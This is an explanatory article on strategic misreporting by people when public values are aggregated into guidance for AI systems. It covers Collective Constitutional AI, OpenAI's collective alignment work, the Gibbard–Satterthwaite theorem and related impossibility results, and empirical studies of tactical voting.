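# Strategic misreporting when public values are aggregated to guide AI

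## From public values to AI guidance, and what counts as a misreport

Strategic misreporting means stating a preference one does not hold in order to move a group's decision closer to what one really wants. For example, a voter might abandon a favourite who has no chance of winning and back the more bearable of the two front-runners. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study this in social choice theory, the field concerned with turning many people's preferences into one decision, and usually call it tactical voting, strategic voting or manipulation. It can now also arise in artificial intelligence (AI), because developers have begun asking members of the public how AI systems should behave and merging the answers into guidance for those systems. A participant who understands how the answers are merged may be able to steer the guidance by answering insincerely.

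### Reports, aggregation rules and results

The details of these schemes vary, but in all of them people report something about their values, a procedure combines the reports, and the result guides an AI. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists the forms that reports can take: approving or disapproving votes, comparisons between two responses, full or partial rankings, numerical ratings, and free text that a language model converts into countable data. A comparison shows which of two responses someone prefers but not by how much. A rating shows how strongly someone feels, but people may use the scale differently.

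An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's reports into one result, and a profile is the full list of those reports. The choice of rule can matter as much as the reports. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 rankings of three options for which three respectable rules each pick a different winner. The Borda rule, which gives an option points for every option ranked below it, picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs, which is built on head-to-head majorities, picks B. Anyone hoping to gain from a false report therefore needs some idea of which rule will process it.

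Aggregating public values may produce a written principle, a ranking of possible responses or a trained policy (the AI's learned way of responding). Sometimes nobody explicitly chooses an aggregation rule. For example, developers who train on human comparisons fit a reward model, a learned scoring function, to many people's answers at once. This merges those people's preferences, whether or not the developers think of it as a vote.

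### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project that covered the whole path from public votes to a trained model. It built on Constitutional AI, a method of training models with a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model receives a prompt, two candidate responses and some of the principles, and judges which response fits the principles better. These judgements become training data for another model.

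For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and told them that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275.

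To aggregate the votes, the researchers first used Polis's standard method to group participants by their voting patterns, which produced two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by group-informed consensus (called group-aware consensus in the paper), the product of its estimated approval rates in the two groups. A statement that one group disliked therefore scored low however much the other group liked it. To match the 95 distinct ideas they counted in Anthropic's existing constitution, they took statements from the top of the public list until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Since an approval rate cannot exceed 1, a statement needed at least about 72% approval in each group to pass, and one equally popular in both needed about 85%. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off.

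The researchers merged near-duplicate statements by hand and reworded each statement as an instruction, so that a call for the AI to be respectful became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one drawn from the public's statements and the other written by Anthropic. The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half, and the public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public constitution did better in all nine categories of a standard test of social bias, and the two models performed equally well on language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution, so the evidence linking votes to behaviour comes from comparisons like these.

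### What developers do with public input now

As of December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets a public vote settle how its models should behave. Anthropic used the public constitution of 2023 to train a separate experimental model; its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) notes that the Claude model then in production used the company's own document. Anthropic has since replaced that document with one that *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents as the company's own vision for Claude's values and behaviour. The new document, *Claude's Constitution*, credits contributors outside the company but describes itself as the final authority on that vision. Anthropic does consult outsiders. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports dialogues with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, in the hope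 that these might inform the constitution, and according to its *Societal Impacts* page, nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in a study of what people want and fear from AI. Neither account describes a rule for turning the contributions into principles.

OpenAI has come closer to a formal procedure. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four candidate responses to between 5 and 20 prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of intended behaviour. Where they disagreed, the team drafted amendments, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. OpenAI staff make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose a change, and a broad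 group drawn from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest revision on October 29, 2026, which reorganises the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges it close to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

A false answer in this kind of consultation can skew the evidence that staff weigh, but staff can still discount it. False answers have a more direct effect when a model is trained on ratings and comparisons, because the answers are used to train the reward model. Conitzer and colleagues note that a standard reward model is vulnerable to evaluators who misreport strategically.

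### A nine-person vote

Suppose nine people must choose one of three rules for how an AI handles a contested political topic. Rule A has the AI decline to discuss the topic, rule B has it summarise the main positions, and rule C has it summarise them and also offer its own opinion. The group votes by plurality, meaning each person names one rule and the rule with the most votes wins. Ties go to A. Four people favour A and four favour B. The ninth ranks C first, then B, then A.

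If everyone votes honestly, A and B get four votes each, C gets one, and A wins on the tie-break. A is the ninth person's last choice. If that person votes for B instead of C, B wins by five votes to four. Their values have not changed, but by claiming a favourite they do not have, they get their second choice instead of their last.

A misreport is a report that differs from the person's real view and is made to change the result. Let *t* be the report that accurately expresses someone's view in the format provided, *r* a different report, *o* everyone else's reports, and *f* the aggregation rule. An honest report produces *f*(*t*, *o*) and a misreport produces *f*(*r*, *o*). The person gains by misreporting if, judging by their real values, they prefer *f*(*r*, *o*) to *f*(*t*, *o*). In the example, *t* is a vote for C, *r* is a vote for B, *f*(*t*, *o*) is A, and *f*(*r*, *o*) is B. A rule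 is strategyproof if no single person can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Plurality fails that test, although the same lie does not always help. If the other eight people instead cast three votes for A, two for B and three for C, an honest ninth vote elects C, the person's favourite. A false vote for B creates a three-way tie, and the tie-break elects A. A person therefore needs to know, or guess well, how others will vote before a false vote can be relied on to help. Conitzer and colleagues grant that not knowing this may weaken the temptation to misreport, but they doubt that designers can count on it, much as engineers cannot count on secrecy to keep a computer system safe. A better voting rule would not remove the problem altogether, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, implies that every reasonable rule for choosing among three or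 more options sometimes rewards a false report.

A ballot can be a misreport whether its effect on the outcome is good or bad. In the original example, five of the nine people prefer B to A, so the ninth person's insincere vote produces the result that a majority would have chosen between the two. But anyone reading the ballots would wrongly conclude that five people think B is the best rule and that nobody wants C. This would mislead a developer who consults the public partly to learn what people value.

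The same reasoning applies to Collective Constitutional AI, with some complications. Its constitution had room for 95 ideas, so statements competed for places, and a participant who knew this could have helped a favoured statement by voting against others they agreed with. The exact cut-off depended on the final votes, however, so it would have been hard to know which statements to vote against. It is also somewhat unclear what honesty requires when the only choices are "agree", "disagree" and "pass". Someone who mildly favours a statement might truthfully choose "agree" or "pass", and picking whichever helps more is hardly a lie, though voting "disagree" would be.

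### Errors, persuasion, agendas and false accounts

Misreporting is one of many ways to manipulate a collective result. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) is the widest survey of them for AI. Baum defines manipulation as any action that alters society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. He sorts manipulations by whether they affect standing (who counts as a member of society), measurement (how a scheme obtains each person's values) or aggregation (how it combines them). He also distinguishes interfering with a scheme's design from interfering with the scheme while it is running.

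| What the manipulation affects | In the design | While the scheme runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals, or keep them from voting |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals; vote tactically |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None, since Baum treats tampering with the count as a change of design |

Tactical voting takes up part of one cell in the table. Baum complains that social choice theorists have concentrated on it at the expense of everything else there, and the complaint is fair for anyone assessing a whole scheme. But a person needs only a ballot to misreport, whereas most of the other entries require power over the scheme or influence over other people.

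Several acts other than misreporting could also have turned A's victory into B's in the nine-person vote. The ninth person might have meant to choose C and clicked on B by accident. The tally would be the same, but this would be an honest error because the person didn't intend to change the result. The remedies for such errors are clearer questions and better screening, and Huang and colleagues used both. They gave early participants sample statements after pilot users proposed irrelevant ones, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Neither step deals with a participant who understands the question and answers it falsely. Nobody can tell an error from a misreport by looking at the vote alone, and Conitzer and colleagues worry that a licence to "correct" people's answers could become a way of removing inconvenient ones.

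Or a supporter of B might have persuaded the ninth person that B really is the best rule. A vote for B would then be honest, because the person's values changed and the vote reflects them. Baum counts persuasion as a form of manipulation but regards much of it as desirable, since people form their moral views through argument and teaching. Disinformation and forced re-education are at the undesirable end of the same range. A strategyproof rule removes the reason to misstate one's values, but it doesn't protect against any of these ways of changing them.

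The organisers mostly control the agenda. If whoever drafts the ballot lists two nearly identical wordings of A, and A's four supporters split evenly between them, B wins with four votes even though all nine people voted sincerely. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that loses a vote once someone lists its two floors as separate options, and they expect near-duplicates to be common among chatbot responses. Collective Constitutional AI gave its organisers many similar chances to influence the result. They wrote 21 opening statements, deleted others (including a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which they thought no constitution could make it able to do), decided which statements said the same thing, and set the length of the final list. Huang and colleagues doubt that the opening statements made a material difference among 275, but they acknowledge that selecting,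 merging and rewording statements could have made the principles less representative of the public. Several people did the merging independently and settled disagreements by consensus. OpenAI's researchers likewise chose the prompts and responses that their participants ranked. None of this implies bad faith, but Baum observes that designers with several defensible options can pick the one that favours their own views, and an outsider would struggle to notice.

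Finally, one of B's supporters might have registered twice. Both votes would state that person's real favourite, so the fraud lies in the number of ballots. Conitzer and colleagues treat resistance to this as a separate property, false-name-proofness, which matters for voting over the internet but hardly at all for a show of hands in a room. A rule can resist one kind of manipulation without resisting the other. In a majority vote between two options, nobody ever gains by voting against their own favourite, yet a second account still doubles a person's weight. Baum adds the more distant worry that if AI systems themselves ever had standing in such a scheme, someone could multiply voters by copying software. By contrast, real people who each vote once but agree beforehand on what false answers to give are misreporting as a group.

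## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, premise by premise

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every nontrivial voting system without an element of chance can reward a false vote, as plurality did in the nine-person example. The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently in 1975. Their theorem concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each person and return one winner. If such a rule accepts every possible ranking, allows at least three options to each win under some profile, doesn't use chance, and is strategyproof, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person's favourite always wins.

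A dictatorship is trivially strategyproof because the dictator gets their favourite by naming it, and nobody else's report makes any difference. Conitzer and colleagues raise the possibility that AI developers might give experienced raters more weight than others, but the theorem also applies to weighted rules, so unequal weights don't prevent strategic misreporting unless one rater's weight settles every case.

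Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, contrasts the result with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is about procedures that turn people's rankings into a complete collective ranking. Many decisions need only a single choice, but the problem remains even when a procedure has to produce only that.

The problem also arises without ranked ballots. Gibbard derived his result from a broader theorem about game forms, which are procedures in which each participant picks an action, such as a ranking, a set of ratings or a written comment, and the actions together determine the outcome. Outside trivial cases, no game form guarantees every participant an action that is best for them whatever the others do, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by replacing rankings with ratings.

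### Why only a dictatorship survives

Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, gives a short proof based on decisive groups. A group is decisive if an option always wins when all the group's members rank it first. The proof starts with the group of all voters and shrinks it, keeping it decisive, until only one voter is left.

The group made up of everyone is decisive. If option A wins under some profile, it keeps winning as people replace their rankings one at a time with rankings that put A first. If one replacement made A lose, a person whose true ranking was the new one could make A, their favourite, win by reporting the old one, and a strategyproof rule does not allow anyone to gain by misreporting. So A wins when everyone ranks it first, and the same argument applies to every other option.

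If everyone's favourite is either A or B, then A or B wins. Suppose something else wins when A's supporters all rank B second and B's supporters all rank A second. Let A's supporters swap A and B one at a time. No swap can make A or B win, because the person making it would prefer either of them to the current winner and would have gained by lying. After the last swap, everyone ranks B first and B still loses, which is impossible. Ninjbat shows that the conclusion holds whatever order people give the options below their favourite.

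One victory against complete opposition is also enough to make a group decisive. Suppose its members all rank A first, everyone else ranks A last, and A wins. The outsiders cannot stop A by changing their reports, because any other result would be a gain from misreporting, which strategy-proofness rules out. The members can reorder their lower choices without hurting A, because they still rank it first. The group can therefore always elect A by ranking it first.

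The group can also elect B. Suppose its members rank A first and B second, while the outsiders rank C first and B last. A wins. Now let the members swap A and B one at a time. After each swap the winner must still be A or B, because otherwise the member who had just swapped would do better to swap back. Once all the members have swapped, everyone's favourite is B or C, so the winner must also be B or C. B therefore wins even though every outsider ranks it last, so the group can always elect B.

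The last step shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose one member, Paula, and all the outsiders rank A first and B last, while the rest of the group ranks B first and A last. Either A or B wins. If B wins, the rest of the group got its first choice even though everyone else ranked it last, so it is decisive without Paula.

If A wins, Paula is decisive on her own. The rest of the group already ranks A last, so it remains to show that A would still win if the outsiders did too:

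1. Paula moves B up to second place. A still wins, because she still ranks it first.
2. The outsiders switch, one at a time, to rankings with C first and B last. If B won after a switch, that outsider would do better to switch back. If anything other than A or B won, Paula could rank B first, which would unite the decisive group behind B and elect it. So A still wins.
3. The rest of the group moves C to the top and keeps A last. A still wins, because these people would welcome any other result.
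4. The outsiders move A to last place, one at a time. Everyone's favourite is now A or C, so only those two can win. C cannot take over, because the outsider whose move elected it already ranked C first and would have gained by lying.

A has now won even though only Paula supports it and everyone else ranks it last, so Paula is decisive. Repeating this step shrinks any decisive group to one person, who is the dictator. The argument needs a third option at several points, and it works only if people may hold whatever rankings the steps require.

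### Two options, restricted rankings and chance

With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. If C had been missing from the nine-person ballot, the ninth person would have voted honestly for B, and B would have won. Some AI training resembles a series of these two-way votes, because raters often compare two responses at a time. But the resulting reward model scores a vast number of possible responses, so the final choice is among far more than two options. Conitzer and colleagues find it hard even to say what the options are, since they could be a few responses to one prompt, all possible responses, or all possible settings of a network.

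A developer could have staff pick two finalists and let the public choose between them. This would make the public vote strategyproof but give the staff much of the power. If an earlier public vote picks the finalists instead, three or more options can still win overall, and the theorem applies to the two votes combined.

The theorem also depends on the premise that people may hold any ranking. The three rules in the example can be placed on a line, from an AI that says least (A) to one that says most (C). If everyone likes rules less the further they are from their favourite, preferences are single-peaked, and the group can line up the nine favourites and adopt the middle one without giving anyone, including the ninth person, a reason to lie. In the example, the middle favourite is B. But someone might rank A first, C second and B last, because they want the AI either to stay out of the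 topic or to be frank about its opinion. If four of the others favour B and four favour C, this person's honest vote makes B the middle favourite, while a false vote for C makes it C, which they prefer to B.

Some people may hold such views about AI. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that organisers cannot make people's preferences single-peaked, and that rejecting ballots that don't fit the pattern would force some people to lie. OpenAI's exercise had no such restriction, and participants could rank the four candidate responses in any of the 24 possible orders.

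A more general way out is to choose at random. Suppose the nine people put their ballots in a hat, draw one, and adopt the rule it names. The ninth person has a one-in-nine chance of getting C. A false vote for B would only move that chance from C to B, which they like less. Random choice may also seem less strange for a language model than for an election, since models already vary their answers to the same prompt, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the options themselves could be probability distributions over responses. But varied answers are not enough by themselves, because if a fixed rule turns reports into probabilities, people may still be able to shift those probabilities by lying. A later theorem of Gibbard's, which Conitzer and Walsh describe, shows that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of rules that each either respond to at most one person or allow at most two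 options to win.

### When several options win

The theorem covers only rules that return exactly one winner. Endriss (2023) notes in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* that no natural voting rule does this without a procedure for breaking ties. AI developers may also want several winners. For example, Collective Constitutional AI produced a list of 95 ideas, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could present several winning answers as bullet points.

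Returning more than one option can remove the motive to lie. Suppose the nine people use a rule that returns every option somebody ranks first. Honest votes return A, B and C. If the ninth person names B instead of C, their favourite drops off the list and A stays on it. But the rule barely narrows the choice, because a single supporter among a million people keeps an option on the list.

Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, show that this weakness is hard to avoid. In their model, a rule returns one or more of at least three options, and participants may disagree about how someone will later choose among them. They prove that no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

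- Every option appears in the result under some profile.
- No person is a dictator whose favourite is always the sole winner.
- The rule returns a single winner when everyone submits the same ranking, and still does so if one person swaps the top two options.
- Nobody can gain by misreporting.

Duggan and Schwartz define gains from lying cautiously. An optimist, who expects the best option in the set to prevail, gains if a lie adds an option better than everything in the honest result. A pessimist, who expects the worst, gains if the worst option after the lie is better than the worst in the honest result. Neither type can gain by lying under the rule that returns every voter's favourite, but that rule fails the condition on single winners, because one voter with a different favourite is enough to produce two winners.

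This model suits a public vote that gives company staff a shortlist, because participants may have very different ideas about what the staff will pick. It suits a constitution less well, since the developer adopts every principle on the list and people care about the combination. Conitzer and Walsh get more encouraging results from other assumptions about how people compare sets of options. Those results apply only while the method for the final choice is unspecified. Once someone fixes a method, such as taking the first option alphabetically, the vote and the final choice together form a rule with one winner, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

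### Rankings of principles

A developer might instead want the public to rank principles by priority. Rankings could also feed directly into training. Conitzer and colleagues propose having several people rank the same responses, merging their rankings with an aggregation rule, and training the reward model on the merged ranking.

Whether a person gains by lying about their ranking depends on which collective rankings they prefer. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that people prefer collective rankings closer to their own, as measured by the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. The Kemeny rule, a prominent method of merging rankings, picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's reported rankings.

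Lederer gives an example with five people, whose true rankings of four options are ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. If all five are honest, the Kemeny rule returns DABC. The fourth person, whose ranking is BCDA, disagrees with that result on four of the six pairs. If they report CBDA instead, the rule returns CDAB, and they disagree with it on only three.

Lederer's main theorem shows that changing the rule would not solve the problem. It covers rules that treat all participants alike and rank one option above another whenever every participant does. No such rule is strategyproof if there are at least five options and an even number of participants, or exactly four options and a number of participants divisible by four. With three or fewer options, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof, given suitable tie-breaking.

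These conditions leave some gaps. Collective Constitutional AI had 1,002 participants, and a panel of that size would fall under the theorem if it ranked five principles but not if it ranked four. Lederer found by computer that suitable strategyproof rules exist for four options with three or five participants. These gaps are of limited use to a designer, though. With at least five options and an odd number of participants (three or more), the impossibility also holds if a rule must respect any comparison on which all but one participant agree, and common rules do this when the panel is large relative to the number of options. Lederer also proves that with four options and any number of participants from three up, no rule is strategyproof if it returns the majority ranking whenever the head-to-head majorities form one.

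The proof of the main theorem relies on a computer. With five options and two participants there are 14,400 profiles, and a rule has to assign one of 120 rankings to each. Lederer wrote the requirements as a logical formula with 227,880 variables and over 59 million clauses. A solver showed in less than a minute that the formula cannot be satisfied, and did the same for four options and four participants. Conventional arguments extend these two cases to larger ones. For example, a rule that met the requirements for six options would also yield one for five, because everyone could rank the sixth last. A written proof of the case with five options runs to more than 20 pages and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times, so checking it by hand would be tedious. Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, has confirmed the entire theorem.

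Lederer's result is weaker than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in one respect. If a rule may treat participants unequally, some strategyproof rules are not dictatorships, though unequal treatment would be awkward to defend in a public consultation. A more serious reservation is that the Kemeny distance gives a disagreement about the two lowest principles as much weight as one about the top two, and many participants would not. Participants who care only about which principle comes first are in the situation that Gibbard and Satterthwaite studied. Lederer leaves open whether some weighting between these extremes would allow an attractive strategyproof rule. For any number of options, the Kemeny rule does meet a weaker standard, under which a lie must not produce a ranking between the person's own and the honest result.

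### Yes-or-no judgments and written constitutions

A constitution is closer to a set of yes-or-no judgments, because each statement is either in or out. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, study such judgments when the statements are logically connected. In their main example, three members of a university committee agree that a candidate deserves tenure if and only if the candidate is good at both teaching and research, but disagree about the candidate.

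| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Deserves tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority votes on all three questions give an inconsistent result. The committee could avoid this with premise-based voting, where it votes only on teaching and research and derives the answer on tenure from those votes. The candidate then gets tenure. But member 3, who thinks that would be wrong, can prevent it by falsely voting "No" on research. If the committee voted only on tenure instead, no member would have a reason to lie, but the committee would reach no judgment about teaching or research.

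A constitution for an AI works much like premise-based voting. The public votes on principles, and the AI's behaviour in particular cases is supposed to follow from them. Someone who cares mainly about one type of behaviour may therefore vote against a principle they accept if they dislike what it would lead the AI to do.

Dietrich and List identify exactly which rules leave no opportunity for strategic misreporting. The group's verdict on each statement must depend only on people's judgments of that statement, and extra support must never turn acceptance into rejection. Collective Constitutional AI did not meet the first requirement because its statements competed for a limited number of places.

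Dropping the limit and deciding every statement separately would satisfy both requirements but could produce contradictions. Dietrich and List prove that if the statements are closely enough connected logically, only a dictatorship can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, reach a consistent verdict on every statement, leave each verdict open to influence, and prevent manipulation. The connections are close enough if a chain of entailments leads from any statement to any other, with the help of further statements if necessary. The tenure questions meet this condition, but a list of logically unrelated principles does not, and separate majority votes on such a list are both consistent and safe from manipulation in this sense. How much the theorem matters for a constitution therefore depends on how far the constitution's principles constrain one another. A group can also avoid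 both contradictions and manipulation by accepting or rejecting a statement only with a large enough supermajority and otherwise leaving it undecided, but it may then have no answer to the questions that divide people most.

A person who can change a verdict by lying does not always have a reason to do so. Dietrich and List give the example of someone who does, an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but does not want the group to say so, because a tax would follow. A committee member who cares only about getting the judgments on teaching and research right has no reason to lie under premise-based voting. But if all members care only about tenure, members 2 and 3 can do no better than to vote "No" on both teaching and research. The committee then denies tenure, as it would have if it had voted on tenure directly. Its records would show that it considered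 the candidate poor at both teaching and research, but a majority thought the candidate good at each.

### How much one bad profile proves

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establishes that someone can gain by lying under at least one profile, but not how many such profiles there are.

In the nine-person vote, the other eight people can vote in 6,561 ways. A false vote for B helps the ninth person in 630 of them, or just under 10%. It hurts that person in 1,540, or about 23%, and makes no difference in the rest. If all these combinations were equally likely and the ninth person had no other information, an honest vote would be the better choice, even under plurality. A designer who accepts protection against misreporting on average therefore has many more rules to choose from. But people usually know something about one another's views. If an earlier round had shown A and B nearly tied and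 C far behind, the false vote for B would be the better choice.

Even with complete information, a useful lie may be hard to find. Under plurality it is easy, because a person need only check what happens if they name each option. It is also easy under the Borda rule, for which Conitzer and Walsh describe a method that ranks the desired winner first and then fills each remaining place with an option that will not overtake it. Instant runoff is harder to manipulate because finding a successful lie is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This gives little protection when there are few options, since a person facing three options can try all six rankings.

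A successful lie can also do good, as the ninth person's did for the majority who preferred B to A. But Conitzer and Walsh describe a case where strategic voting does harm. Most people like a third candidate, but nobody realises it, so each voter expects that candidate to do badly and votes for someone else. The candidate loses, though they might have won under almost any rule if people had voted honestly.

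## How often people misreport, and when it does harm

Almost every rule sometimes rewards misreporting, but this matters little if few people misreport. Counting those who do is hard because a ballot records a choice and not the preference behind it. Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, cites a proof that the results of any one election are consistent with everyone having voted sincerely. Researchers can ask people whom they prefer and how they voted, but the answers are unreliable, and estimates of strategic voting differ by up to a factor of seven depending on survey design. More recent studies instead look for situations in which sincere and strategic voters would behave differently.

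### Strategic voters and false votes

In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) distinguish strategic voting from misaligned voting, which earlier studies had confused. A strategic voter considers which candidates could win and votes where it might make a difference. A misaligned vote is a vote for someone other than the voter's favourite, and only these votes are misreports. Many strategic voters never cast one, because their favourite is a front-runner and they vote for that person, as sincere voters would.

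To estimate both, Kawai and Watanabe used local results from Japanese general elections. Their 2010 draft of *Inferring Strategic Voting* explains the idea with two equally liberal towns, one in a liberal electoral district and the other in a conservative district where the liberal candidate has little chance. Sincere voters would vote in much the same way in both towns, but strategic voters in the conservative district would switch to a centrist candidate. From such differences, the published study estimates that 63.4% to 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of votes were misaligned.

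A few false votes can still change election results substantially when margins are small. The 2010 draft estimated a slightly higher share of misaligned votes. In its simulation of the same elections with everyone voting sincerely, one party gained 17 to 40 of the 175 seats, and another lost 20 to 45.

Spenkuch found a more direct test in Germany, where each person casts two votes. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines its share of seats in parliament, so nearly everyone does best to vote for the party they want to strengthen. The candidate vote elects a local representative by plurality, so it is wasted on anyone with no chance of winning. Spenkuch compared the two votes precinct by precinct in 2005 and 2009. A hopeless candidate's vote would rise one for one with the party's list vote if all voters were sincere, and not at all if all were strategic. The actual relationship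 implied that about 35% of voters abandon a favourite who has no chance of winning. Without these voters, about one district in ten would have had a different winner, although the effects on the parties' seat totals partly cancelled out.

That 35% describes what people do when their favourite cannot win, so it is comparable to Kawai and Watanabe's estimate of strategic voters, not to their estimate of misaligned votes. The same population could therefore produce very few false reports in one consultation and many in another, depending on how many people think their first choice cannot win.

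Some voters also act strategically when extra votes would lose a party a seat. *Please Don't Vote for Me* (Spenkuch, 2012) studies a 2005 by-election in Dresden, held two weeks after the rest of Germany had voted. Because of a flaw in the formula for allocating seats, the Christian Democrats stood to lose a seat if they won more than about 41,000 list votes there, and the press covered this heavily. They won 38,208, down from 49,638 in 2002, while their share of the candidate vote, which could still help them, went up. Some of their supporters stayed at home or voted for the party's usual coalition partner, and some supporters of the rival Social Democrats voted for the Christian Democrats to hurt them. Spenkuch's draft estimates that at least 12% of eligible voters reacted strategically, and his later work gives the lower bound as 9%.

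It is less clear why people vote strategically, since one vote hardly ever decides a parliamentary election. Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, tested whether people vote to affect the outcome or to express support for their favourite. Neither theory could explain the most prominent features of the German election data, and voters did not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types.

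### How the voting rule affects honesty

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can have the same people vote under different rules and can set their preferences by paying them according to who wins. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports such an experiment with 734 participants in France and Canada. Five candidates stood at fixed points on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant randomly drew a position on the line and earned 20 euros (or Canadian dollars) minus their distance from the winner. Groups held four elections in a row under each rule and saw the results after each one. The researchers then tested which account of voting best predicted how participants voted.

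| Rule | Best account by the fourth election | How well it fitted | Elections won by the centrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Strategic voting | 54% of votes in the first election, 87% in the fourth | 49% |
| Two rounds | Voting for one's favourite among the three leading candidates | 64% in the first, 76% in the fourth | 54% |
| Approval voting | Strategic voting | 87% of choices overall | 79% |
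| Instant runoff | Sincere ranking | 91% of pairs of candidates overall | 0% |

Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when the reasoning is easy, and otherwise follow rules of thumb or vote sincerely. In a two-round election, for example, voters can benefit from helping a weak opponent reach the second round, but few participants reasoned so indirectly.

Under approval voting, participants could approve as many candidates as they liked. The strategic method is to approve everyone you prefer to the likely winner, and people mostly did this. They rarely had to lie to do so, and in only 1.5% of the comparisons someone approved one candidate but not another they liked better. People were choosing how much they had to like a candidate to approve them, much as a Polis participant can choose between "agree" and "pass" for a statement they mildly favour. When a rule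 allows this kind of choice, many people may vote strategically but few may report false preferences.

The 91% figure for instant runoff is less reassuring than it looks. Van der Straeten and colleagues did not work out how a strategic voter would have voted under that rule, so they could not compare the two accounts. A ranking of five candidates also contains ten pairs, so if nearly everyone reversed a single pair, the figure would still be about 91%.

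In one experiment, a more complex voting rule made people worse at manipulating but did not make most of them honest. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting*, had participants rank three or four candidates in elections where computers cast all the other votes. Participants had to pass a test on the rules, and they could see the other ballots before voting. They found the most profitable ballot less often under instant runoff than under the simpler Borda rule, and they voted sincerely more often, but sincere ballots were still a small minority under instant runoff. Many participants swapped their top two candidates, and others copied the computers' rankings. They would have earned more under instant runoff by submitting the ballots they had cast under Borda, and they did not improve with practice.

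Under instant runoff, voters can sometimes get a better result by swapping their top two choices. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki describe a voter who prefers A to B and B to C. If A and B are equally likely to reach the final round but only B could beat C, the voter may do better to rank B first. To measure how often such chances arise, they took the preferences of about 220,000 people from 160 election surveys and calculated what each would gain by voting strategically, given an imperfect forecast of the result. When forecasts were fairly precise and most other people voted sincerely, the average gain was about five times larger under plurality than under instant runoff. However, when forecasts were precise and everyone else was sincere, more people had something to gain, if only a little, under instant runoff than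 under plurality. These opportunities under instant runoff mostly disappeared as forecasts got worse or as others became more strategic.

*The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting election* reports simulations in which a single vote was about equally likely to be decisive under both rules, and suggests that the two rules may offer similar strategic opportunities. This is compatible with Eggers and Nowacki's result, because even when a vote is decisive, an honest vote may serve the voter at least as well as a false one.

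Honest ballots did not guarantee a good result either. In the experiment by Van der Straeten and colleagues, the centrist candidate would have beaten every rival head to head. The centrist lost all 16 elections under instant runoff, where rankings were closest to sincere, but won 19 of 24 under approval voting, where people were openly strategic.

### From elections to value surveys

A survey about how an AI should behave has no parties, campaigns or polls, and one participant's answers will rarely change the result. That small chance of making a difference is weak protection against misreporting. In German parliamentary elections, about a third of voters abandon a favourite with no real chance of winning, even though a single vote there is even less likely to matter.

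Not knowing other people's answers is probably a better protection against misreporting. In the laboratory study, among votes where the participant's real favourite was clear, 69% went to that favourite in the first plurality election, before anyone had seen a result, and 45% did in the fourth. Someone who answers a value survey once, without knowing how others are answering, is in much the same position as a participant in the first election. Publishing running totals, or repeating a consultation with the same people, would bring respondents closer to the position of participants in the fourth.

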